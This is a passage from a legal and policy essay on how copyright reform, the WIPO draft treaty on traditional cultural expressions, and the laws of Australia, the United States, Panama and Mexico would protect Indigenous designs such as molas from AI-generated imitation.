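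Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, an overview for small companies, discusses payment for creators and penalties but not ICIP or community ownership.

None of the committee's recommendations is law, and the committee did not explain how a payment system would work. Bansal thinks its report has conflicting aims, because it calls for stronger copyright and also for Australia to remain attractive to AI investors. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed a finding that creators must keep control of their work. If the government acts on that finding, it will have to reject at least the statutory licence.

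Four days before the report came out, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. According to Bansal, a payment scheme would allow training to go ahead at a price, while claimants in the class action would argue that developers needed consent. Individual Indigenous artists could presumably join such a case over their own copyrights. A clan would have to rely on von Doussa's 1998 suggestion and persuade the court that the artist had failed to act.

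### Would payment be enough?

In 1972 the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect something. Under a property rule, nobody may take it unless the owner agrees to sell. Under a liability rule, anybody may take it if they pay a price that a third party sets. If the law makes it inalienable, even a willing owner may not sell it.

Copyright is mostly a property rule, meaning that others need the owner's permission to use a work. A statutory licence would turn it into a liability rule, which would let them use the work without permission if they paid. The other options are in between, because an owner can refuse but has to know about the scheme and act in time.

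| Scheme | If the copyright owner does nothing | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing | Developers may not train on the work | Yes |
| Extended collective licensing | A collecting society can license the work | Yes, by opting out |
| Statutory licensing | Developers may train on the work if they pay | No |
| First leaked option | Companies with enough other deals may train on the work | Only by digitally protecting it |
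| Second leaked option | A collecting society or similar body can license the work | Only by digitally protecting it |

Many ICIP claims need at least a property rule, and claims about restricted designs come closer to needing an inalienability rule. Marika could not have approved the carpets on her own, because the image belonged to her clan.

The carpet case shows the limits of a liability rule. The importer offered the artists a small payment for each carpet. If Australia had had a statutory licence for carpets, a similar fee would have made the carpets legal. Marika would have been paid but unable to sue, and people would still have walked on an image of her clan's sacred waterhole. She might still have faced penalties under Yolŋu law. However generous the fee, such a scheme would not give artists and their clans the power to refuse these uses, which is their central claim.

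None of the options in the table includes rules on outputs. With such rules, the law could make developers pay for training and deal with offensive outputs separately. A developer could argue for this approach on the grounds that people walk on carpets, whereas a model might learn from Marika's print without ever producing anything like it. But to block restricted designs, the developer would need to know what they are, so it would still have to consult the communities. Some communities also object to the copying itself.

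Sally Scales, a Pitjantjatjara artist who chairs the National Gallery of Australia's First Nations Advisory Group, said that when AI images borrow from First Nations art, the artists can lose some control over the work and its cultural meaning (EconoTimes, *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control*, 2026). A Macquarie University report, *Relational Futures* (2026), calls for consent, control and community governance of data in all AI systems, and for formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people, which payment alone would not provide.

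There is still a decent case for payment. Developers have already trained on a great deal of Australian work, and Morrow notes that undoing this would mean rebuilding the models from scratch. It is too late for artists to keep their work out of those models, but they could still be paid for it. In a 2025 survey of more than 890 visual artists by NAVA, an Australian arts organisation, 73 percent supported compensation when AI systems train on their work. The survey was not specifically about First Nations artists, but a painter who sells public stories to tourists may reasonably prefer a small regular payment to a right of refusal that she can't afford to enforce. NAVA wants both payment and opt-in consent.

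So payment could be a useful remedy for past training and for work that an artist is free to sell, but it becomes a problem when it replaces permission in all other cases.

### Refusal by the wrong person

Even a complete right to refuse AI training under copyright would often belong to someone other than the community whose culture is being used. Whoever writes down an oral story owns the copyright in that version, so an anthropologist who published a clan's story in 1975 could probably license the book for AI training without asking the clan.

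Opting out would be even harder. If photographs of one bark painting appear on the websites of an art centre, a museum, an auction house and a tourist, the art centre can add a file to its own site that asks crawlers to stay away, but it can't control the other three. A letter published by the News/Media Alliance calls such files an "unworkable" way to opt out. If protection has to travel with each copy, the painting is protected only when every website cooperates, and the clan may not run any of them.

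Under the first leaked option, a company could also meet its quota of deals by signing with record labels and newspapers, and then train on the clan's bark painting without the clan's agreement because the painting is "unprotected". Under the second option, a collecting society could license the work of an artist who stayed out because her elders told her not to join.

AI schemes would also put an artist in an awkward position under the *Bulun Bulun* decision. If she has to take reasonable steps to protect her clan's designs, she might have to opt out of every scheme on time, and she could breach her duty by signing up for payments. No court seems to have considered this, but it follows fairly naturally from von Doussa's reasoning. It would be unfair to leave individual artists to find out for themselves.

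The government could avoid much of this by excluding ICIP from any compulsory or extended licence, so that developers always had to ask permission. Deciding what to exclude would be difficult, because a public register of restricted designs would have to describe them, which could itself break the restriction. A community could instead name the places, ancestors and kinds of ceremony that require permission, and give developers a contact. Museums, many of which already know which of their collections are sensitive, could add the same information to their catalogues. Some material would still be missed, particularly photographs without useful captions, but developers could no longer claim that a general licence covered everything.

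Technology companies would object to the cost and the uncertainty, since an AI company that wants billions of pictures cannot contact a custodian about each one. But it can leave out the material it hasn't cleared. An image generator trained without Bulun Bulun's painting might draw magpie geese a little less well, but it would still be a good generator.

The order of the two laws also matters, because draft copyright legislation could arrive in early 2027, while the ICIP law has no published date. If parliament creates a broad training licence first, companies could lawfully train models on clan designs before any community has a right to stop them. A later ICIP law might apply only to new uses, and even if it covered earlier ones, someone would have to retrain the models. Parliament could prevent this with a clause in the copyright bill stating that no AI licence authorises the use of ICIP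 without its custodians' consent.

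## The treaty talks on traditional cultural expressions and the laws in force elsewhere

An Australian law on community ownership would apply only in Australia, so it would do little about a company in one country that generates an "Aboriginal" or "Navajo" pattern with a model from a second and sells it in a third. Because national laws have this limit, Indigenous organisations have been asking for international rules since long before image generators existed. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is the strongest statement of their claim so far.

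### What Article 31 promises

Article 31(1) gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" what they have inherited, including their knowledge and their cultural expressions, and it extends the same right to any intellectual property in these things. The examples listed include designs, oral traditions, and visual and performing arts. Governments must, under Article 31(2), take effective measures together with Indigenous peoples to recognise and protect these rights.

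This wording covers most of what the Wandjina's custodians or the Ngunnawal could want, but the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration as a resolution, which does not bind governments as a treaty does. The vote in 2007 was 144 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but have all since endorsed it.

Some lawyers argue that parts of the Declaration restate customary international law, which binds governments even without a treaty. This argument is hard to make about intellectual property, because governments have been negotiating this subject at WIPO since 2001 and still disagree about whether communities should have enforceable rights.

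A country can also bring the Declaration into its own law. Bolivia did so in 2007, and a 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration. Even then, the duty in Article 31 falls on governments. A Haida carver could use it to press the federal government for better legislation, but probably not to sue a website that sells AI-generated crests.

### A mola shawl under the draft treaty

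A WIPO committee is trying to turn the general promise into detailed rules. Its current text, *The Protection of Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2025), has 16 articles, many of them in several rival versions. Square brackets mark wording that the negotiators have not agreed on, and they enclose single words, sentences and most of the articles.

Suppose a company asks an image generator for a "Guna mola with birds" and prints one of the results on polyester shawls. The Guna live mainly on the Caribbean coast of Panama. Guna women make molas by stitching layers of coloured cloth together and cutting through them to form a picture, and wear the panels on their blouses. The company's pattern has the thick outlines and narrow bands of colour of a mola but matches no particular mola, so a copyright claim would probably fail.

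The draft's beneficiaries are Indigenous peoples and local communities, which clearly include the Guna. Their molas should qualify as protected expressions. Under the main version, an expression must come from the community, be part of its identity and heritage, be held collectively, and be passed on within or between generations. Protection lasts as long as the expression meets these criteria and does not require registration.

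A rival version would protect only expressions that a community has passed on for at least fifty years or five generations. Mola-making is old enough, but Guna women have always taken up new subjects, including rockets and advertisements, so a company could argue that a recent design is too new. In *Chair’s Notes following IGC 52*, the committee's chair, Fisher (2026), asks the negotiators how to tell an innovation that belongs to an individual member of a people from one that belongs to the people. This is hard to decide for molas because one person makes each panel, using a technique that thousands share.

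The next question is whether the company has "used" a mola. In one version of the draft, the product has to include the traditional expression, and the company could argue that its shawl includes only a new picture that looks like a mola. The facilitators, who redraft the text for the negotiators, have proposed a wider definition that also covers a product "developed or obtained on the basis of" a traditional expression. The shawl fits that definition well, especially as the prompt named the Guna.

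What the Guna could then demand depends on Article 5, which exists in four main forms. (A fifth is a lightly edited copy of the facilitators' text.)

| Version of Article 5 | Sacred or secret designs | Designs the community shares openly | Designs widely known outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitators' text | Exclusive collective rights, including the right to refuse | A fair share of the benefits, credit and respect for integrity | No separate rule |
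| Alternative 1 | Governments choose among exclusive rights, moral protection, unfair competition rules and other measures | The same choice | No protection |
| Alternative 2 | Legal or policy measures that let the community control the design | Governments encourage users to give credit and seek an agreement | Governments encourage credit and respect, and users may owe a fee to a fund |
| Alternative 3 | Governments explore whether existing measures are adequate | Model contracts and voluntary codes | No protection |

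Molas are an open art, which Guna women sell to tourists. Under the facilitators' text, the Guna could therefore claim credit and some of the money from the shawl but could not forbid it. Custodians of a sacred figure such as the Wandjina would get the right to refuse. This division is sensible and roughly matches the one communities themselves draw between public and restricted designs. It fits less well where a people is happy to sell an open design but does not want outsiders to make it.

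The fabricated Wandjina on Facebook might not be covered at all, because both definitions of "use" concern products, processes and research. A free picture on a history page is hard to describe as any of these.

Only the draft's wider wording, not the narrower one, would cover the shawl and require a credit and a payment. Even the wider wording could provide little protection, depending on the exceptions.

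### Exceptions large enough for a shawl

The facilitators would let governments make exceptions that do not unreasonably prejudice a community's legitimate interests. A much broader version would let people use a traditional expression in any way that national copyright law lets them use a copyrighted work. This would defeat much of the treaty's purpose. Copyright permits imitation of a style, so the company could sell its shawls without crediting or paying anyone. In a country with a text and data mining exception, developers could also train models on photographs of molas.

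The same version makes an exception for creative works "inspired by, based on, or borrowed from" traditional expressions. Without it, a painter influenced by molas seen in a museum might face a legal claim. But the exception would also protect websites that describe their AI pictures as "inspired by Songlines".

A narrower form of this exception elsewhere in the draft covers only an original work and does not apply to sacred or secret expressions. The words "of authorship" follow "original work" in brackets. If the negotiators keep them, the exception might exclude a generated pattern with no human author but still cover a person's painting. It is not clear that anyone intended this, but it would usefully protect artists' freedom to borrow without extending that freedom to bulk generation.

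People who had no reason to know that an expression was protected could also be excused. This would not help a company that typed "Guna mola" into an AI tool, but someone who asks for "bright layered birds" might get a pattern close to a mola without ever having heard of the Guna. Such ignorance was less likely when imitators needed an original to look at.

The facilitators' definition of use covers including a traditional expression in research and development, whether commercial or not. Putting thousands of mola photographs into an AI training set seems to qualify. The older definition covers research only if it leads to profit-making or commercial purposes, so it might not cover a university that released a free model.

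Developers have already trained many models on such pictures. One option in the draft would give people who were already using traditional expressions a reasonable time to comply with the new rules, and another would let them continue. Neither option specifies whether a company that trained a generator in 2023 and still sells access to it in 2030 is continuing an old use or only benefiting from a finished one, though developers would presumably say the use is finished.

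Negotiators should keep the bracketed version of the enforcement article that would let Indigenous peoples start proceedings themselves without having to prove economic harm. That would suit the Wandjina's custodians, whose complaint was not mainly about lost sales. A weaker version would only commit governments to adopting appropriate measures.

### Ten days in March

The committee's 52nd session, held in Geneva from 4 to 13 March 2026, ended without agreement on the text. Negotiators discussed who should benefit, which expressions should qualify, what the treaty is for and how far protection should go, then carried the draft forward unchanged.

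Much of the argument was about the brackets around the word "Peoples". The Indigenous Caucus, which speaks for the Indigenous representatives at the talks, wants them removed. Some governments have been wary of the plural because peoples have a right to self-determination in international law. *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled* (Namboodiri, 2026) reports that the caucus said it was disappointed to have failed again. But Fisher, who is Māori and the first Indigenous person to chair the committee, thinks the constitutional problem behind the brackets is "all but resolved", with one government still looking for suitable wording.

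The deeper disagreement is about what kind of instrument to make. The caucus wants communities to hold rights and their customary laws to be recognized. The European Union wants governments to commit to measures instead. The Council of the EU (2025) said that any instrument should be non-binding, flexible and coherent with the existing intellectual property system.

Fisher reports that many participants consider the two approaches compatible, because a government can recognise a right through a measure. A law that lets the Guna sue does this, but a voluntary code for fashion companies does not, because a company can ignore it. INBRAPI, a Brazilian Indigenous organisation, told the committee that leaving out rights would lead to misappropriation, and it seems to have the better argument on this point. More governments might accept the EU's approach, which is an advantage, but they would be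 agreeing to much less.

African and Latin American governments were also unhappy with how the committee spent its time. The session began with presentations on national experience, which the EU and Group B, the group of developed countries, consider useful preparation. South Africa, speaking for the African Group, said the presentations had delayed the negotiations in breach of the committee's mandate. The Latin American and Caribbean group was milder and wanted organisers to choose the topics in advance and spread the presentations among the negotiating sessions. Peru, speaking for itself, called for *sui generis* protection, a purpose-built system instead of an extension of copyright.

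Namboodiri says the developed countries are stalling. He was writing for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that generally sides with developing countries, so his judgement is not neutral. But China also told the committee that the talks had made no substantive progress and should not need another 25 years.

The United States and Japan proposed a questionnaire about countries that already have special laws for traditional knowledge and cultural expressions. IP-Watch's *WIPO IGC seeks progress on Traditional Knowledge, Cultural Expressions* (2026) reports that they argued this would give the negotiations a firmer basis in evidence. The African Group asked who would pay for the survey, how it would work and when it would finish.

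Evidence about these laws would be valuable because some are more than twenty years old and outsiders know little about how they work in practice. However, WIPO's member governments had already told its staff to keep collecting and publishing information on such laws, according to WIPO's *Report on the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2025). In the same decision, they said studies must not delay the negotiations or become a precondition for them. It would be hard to object to a short questionnaire that ran alongside the drafting. The committee put off its decision.

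Indigenous peoples have a weak position in talks about their own heritage. Only governments are members of WIPO, so Indigenous representatives cannot put changes into the text directly. Valmaine Toki, a law professor, called this a "flawed process". The voluntary fund for representatives' travel to Geneva was nearly empty and supported only two of them in March. The caucus wants WIPO to pay from its regular budget. Article 31 requires governments to protect these rights "in conjunction with indigenous peoples", and funding two representatives does little to meet that requirement.

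The committee met again from 16 to 25 September 2026 for its 53rd session. WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) listed the same draft articles and the same American proposal. There is no sign that the session produced an agreed text. A 54th session is due in March or April 2027. In July 2027, WIPO's General Assembly will decide whether to continue negotiations, call a diplomatic conference where governments would adopt a treaty, or do both.

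Separating traditional cultural expressions from traditional knowledge might help, because a treaty about designs and songs would not have to settle arguments about medicinal plants. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that follows the talks, argued in July that the two subjects raise different problems and need separate instruments (KEI, *WIPO General Assembly 2026*, 2026).

Even if a conference adopted a treaty, countries would still have to ratify it. In 2024 WIPO's members adopted a treaty on genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them, after nearly 25 years of work. It will take effect only after 15 countries ratify it, and IP-Watch counted three ratifications in March 2026.

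### Where AI comes into it

The draft articles do not mention AI. Neither do Fisher's notes, except in a footnote where he states that he wrote them without it.

AI did come up at a side event during the September session. The World Health Organization and Knowledge Ecology International held the event, on traditional medicine, on 22 September (WHO, 2026). Margo Bagley of Emory University said that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on traditional knowledge but might also make it harder to trace what the knowledge holders had contributed. The same difficulty arises with a generator trained on the textiles of a hundred peoples. But the event was about medicine, and side events do not change the draft.

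The omission may not matter much, because a general phrase such as "developed on the basis of" can cover image generators, looms and later technologies, while a clause about the AI models of 2026 would become outdated. It would still help if the negotiators settled whether training a model on traditional cultural expressions counts as using them. If they don't, each country's courts will have to decide, and developers can choose where to train.

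### The same shawl in the United States

Several countries have passed their own laws without waiting for a treaty, and these laws are of two broad kinds. Truth-in-labelling laws forbid sellers to lie about who made something, and community ownership laws forbid outsiders to reproduce a community's work without permission. To compare them, suppose the company changes one word of its prompt to produce three versions of its shawl, imitating the designs of the Navajo in the United States, the Guna in Panama and the Otomí in Mexico, whose embroidered animals are widely copied.

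| | United States: Indian Arts and Crafts Act (1990) | Panama: Law 20 (2000) | Mexico: federal law on Indigenous and Afro-Mexican cultural heritage (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Do not falsely suggest that Native Americans made the goods | Get the community's consent before reproducing a registered design commercially | Get the community's free, prior and informed consent |
| Who can act | Tribes, Native American artists and their organisations, and the federal government | Indigenous authorities, through government officials | Communities, through government agencies and prosecutors |
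| Penalty | For a first offence by an individual, up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, or less for small sales; damages in civil cases | A fine of $1,000 to $5,000, doubled for repeat offenders | Up to ten years in prison for the most serious offences, and fines that could reach about 4.5 million pesos when the law passed |

In the United States, the company would break the law by selling a "Navajo shawl", because buyers would assume that a Navajo person had made it. A tribe could claim three times its losses or at least $1,000 for each day the shawl was on offer, whichever was greater, so it would not need to prove that it had lost sales.

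The company could avoid all this by calling the product a "Navajo-style shawl, AI design, printed in China". In a 2005 case about jewellery, *Native American Arts v Waldron*, a federal appeals court said that non-Indian makers may advertise a resemblance to Indian work as long as they prevent confusion about who made it. The Act therefore protects buyers from deception and artists from dishonest competitors, but gives the Navajo no control over honestly labelled imitations.

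The Act can also work against Native American artists who use AI. Under its regulations, a product designed by an Indian but made by non-Indian labour is not an "Indian product". A Navajo artist who developed a pattern with an image generator and sent it to a textile factory staffed by non-Indians could not sell the result as Navajo-made. The rule seems reasonable for a shawl that buyers expect to be handwoven, but it does little to acknowledge the artist's design work.

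Officials enforced the Act weakly for years. The US Government Accountability Office found that the responsible board received 649 complaints between 2006 and 2010, and that none led to a case in federal court. Prosecutors have since become more active. In 2018 a New Mexico jewellery dealer, Nael Ali, received six months in prison for selling jewellery from the Philippines as Native American. In 2023 a court sentenced Cristobal Rodrigo to two years for selling Philippine carvings as Alaska Native work in his family's shops in Ketchikan.

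Tribes can also sue themselves. The Navajo Nation sued the clothing chain Urban Outfitters in 2012 over its "Navajo" products, relying on this Act and the Nation's own trade marks. They settled in 2016. All these defendants had shops, stock or employees in the United States, which made them easy to find.

### The same shawl in Panama and Mexico

Panama's law lets an Indigenous people register a traditional design, song or craft as its collective property, through its congress or other traditional authorities. Registration is free and does not expire. The Guna registered the mola in 2002. After that, a company that wanted to reproduce molas industrially in Panama needed their consent, even if it labelled the copies honestly. Lawmakers made some compromises, such as exempting small non-Indigenous artisans in part of western Panama who already made replicas of Indigenous crafts.

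If the company sold its AI shawls in Panama City, officials could treat them as unauthorised reproductions, since the law covers partial as well as complete reproductions. The company might argue that a generated pattern does not reproduce any mola, even in part, but this argument would be weaker than it is in copyright law because the Guna registered the mola as a type of work, not just one panel. Half of any fine would go to the Guna.

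The top fine for a first offence is $5,000, though, so a successful shawl company could pay it and carry on as before. There is little public record of how often officials have imposed these fines, so it is hard to say whether the law deters anyone.

The law mostly did not apply to the best-known dispute over molas since then. In 2019 Nike announced a "Puerto Rico" edition of a shoe with a mola pattern. The Guna objected that the pattern was theirs and that nobody had asked them. Nike apologised for misstating the design's origin and cancelled the launch, which was the result the Guna wanted. Panamanian officials could not have stopped Nike from selling the shoes in New York, but having a registered right probably made the Guna's claim easier to explain to journalists.

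Mexico's law is broader and much harsher. It recognises Indigenous and Afro-Mexican communities as the permanent collective owners of their cultural heritage. Outsiders need the community's consent and a contract to use any part of it commercially. The law covers imitations as well as exact copies, so the company would have trouble defending an "Otomí" shawl sold in Mexico, however clearly it disclosed its use of AI.

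It is less clear whose consent a company would need. Embroiderers in many villages around Tenango de Doria make similar animals, so a company acting in good faith might ask the wrong village. Critics in Mexico also complained that legislators had not properly consulted Indigenous communities about the law itself.

The Mexican government has so far pressured companies more visibly than it has punished them. In August 2025 Mexican officials objected to an Adidas shoe by the American designer Willy Chavarria that closely resembled the woven sandals of Villa Hidalgo Yalálag, a Zapotec town in Oaxaca. Adidas sent representatives to the town to apologise in public. The law's severe penalties may have encouraged the apology, but Mexican officials had already obtained apologies from fashion brands before 2022. There is no well-known case of a designer or anyone at a company going to prison under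 the law.

Prison is a poor remedy for copying a shawl design. A maximum sentence of ten years could frighten small designers away from honest collaborations, while a company without people or property in Mexico has little reason to fear it. Fines in proportion to sales, paid to the community, would probably do more good.

### A file sold from abroad

All three laws work best when officials can seize a physical object. American customs rules require many imported crafts in a Native American style to carry a permanent mark of their country of origin, and Panama treats imported imitations of traditional dress as contraband. An inspector could apply either rule to a box of the company's shawls.

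If the company instead sells only the pattern, as a $3 image file for customers to print themselves, the file never passes through customs. In the United States, it is not settled whether a download is one of the "goods" the Act covers, since Congress had jewellery, pottery and rugs in mind. The Panamanian and Mexican laws protect designs as well as objects, so the lack of a physical shawl matters less there. But officials in either country would need to find the seller, establish that the sale happened on their territory and then collect a fine from somebody in, say, Estonia.

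The Guna also have no claim under the American Act if the buyer is in Texas, because the Act protects only tribes and artists from the United States. A treaty could change this, since one article of the WIPO draft would have each country give foreign communities the same rights as its own. If the United States joined such a treaty, the Guna could sue a seller or marketplace there in American courts. But they would have only the rights that American law gave Native Americans, and if those rights still covered only labelling, the company could label its file correctly and keep selling it.

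A marketplace is often easier to reach than the seller, because it has offices and handles the payments. The American Act allows civil claims against people who offer goods "directly or indirectly", which might include a marketplace. The marketplace would probably argue that US law shields it from liability for other people's listings. The Panamanian and Mexican governments could try to negotiate with the large sites, as Mexico has done with fashion brands. A site that agreed to remove unauthorised molas would still need to recognise them, so the Guna might have to do much of the searching, as communities do on Redbubble.
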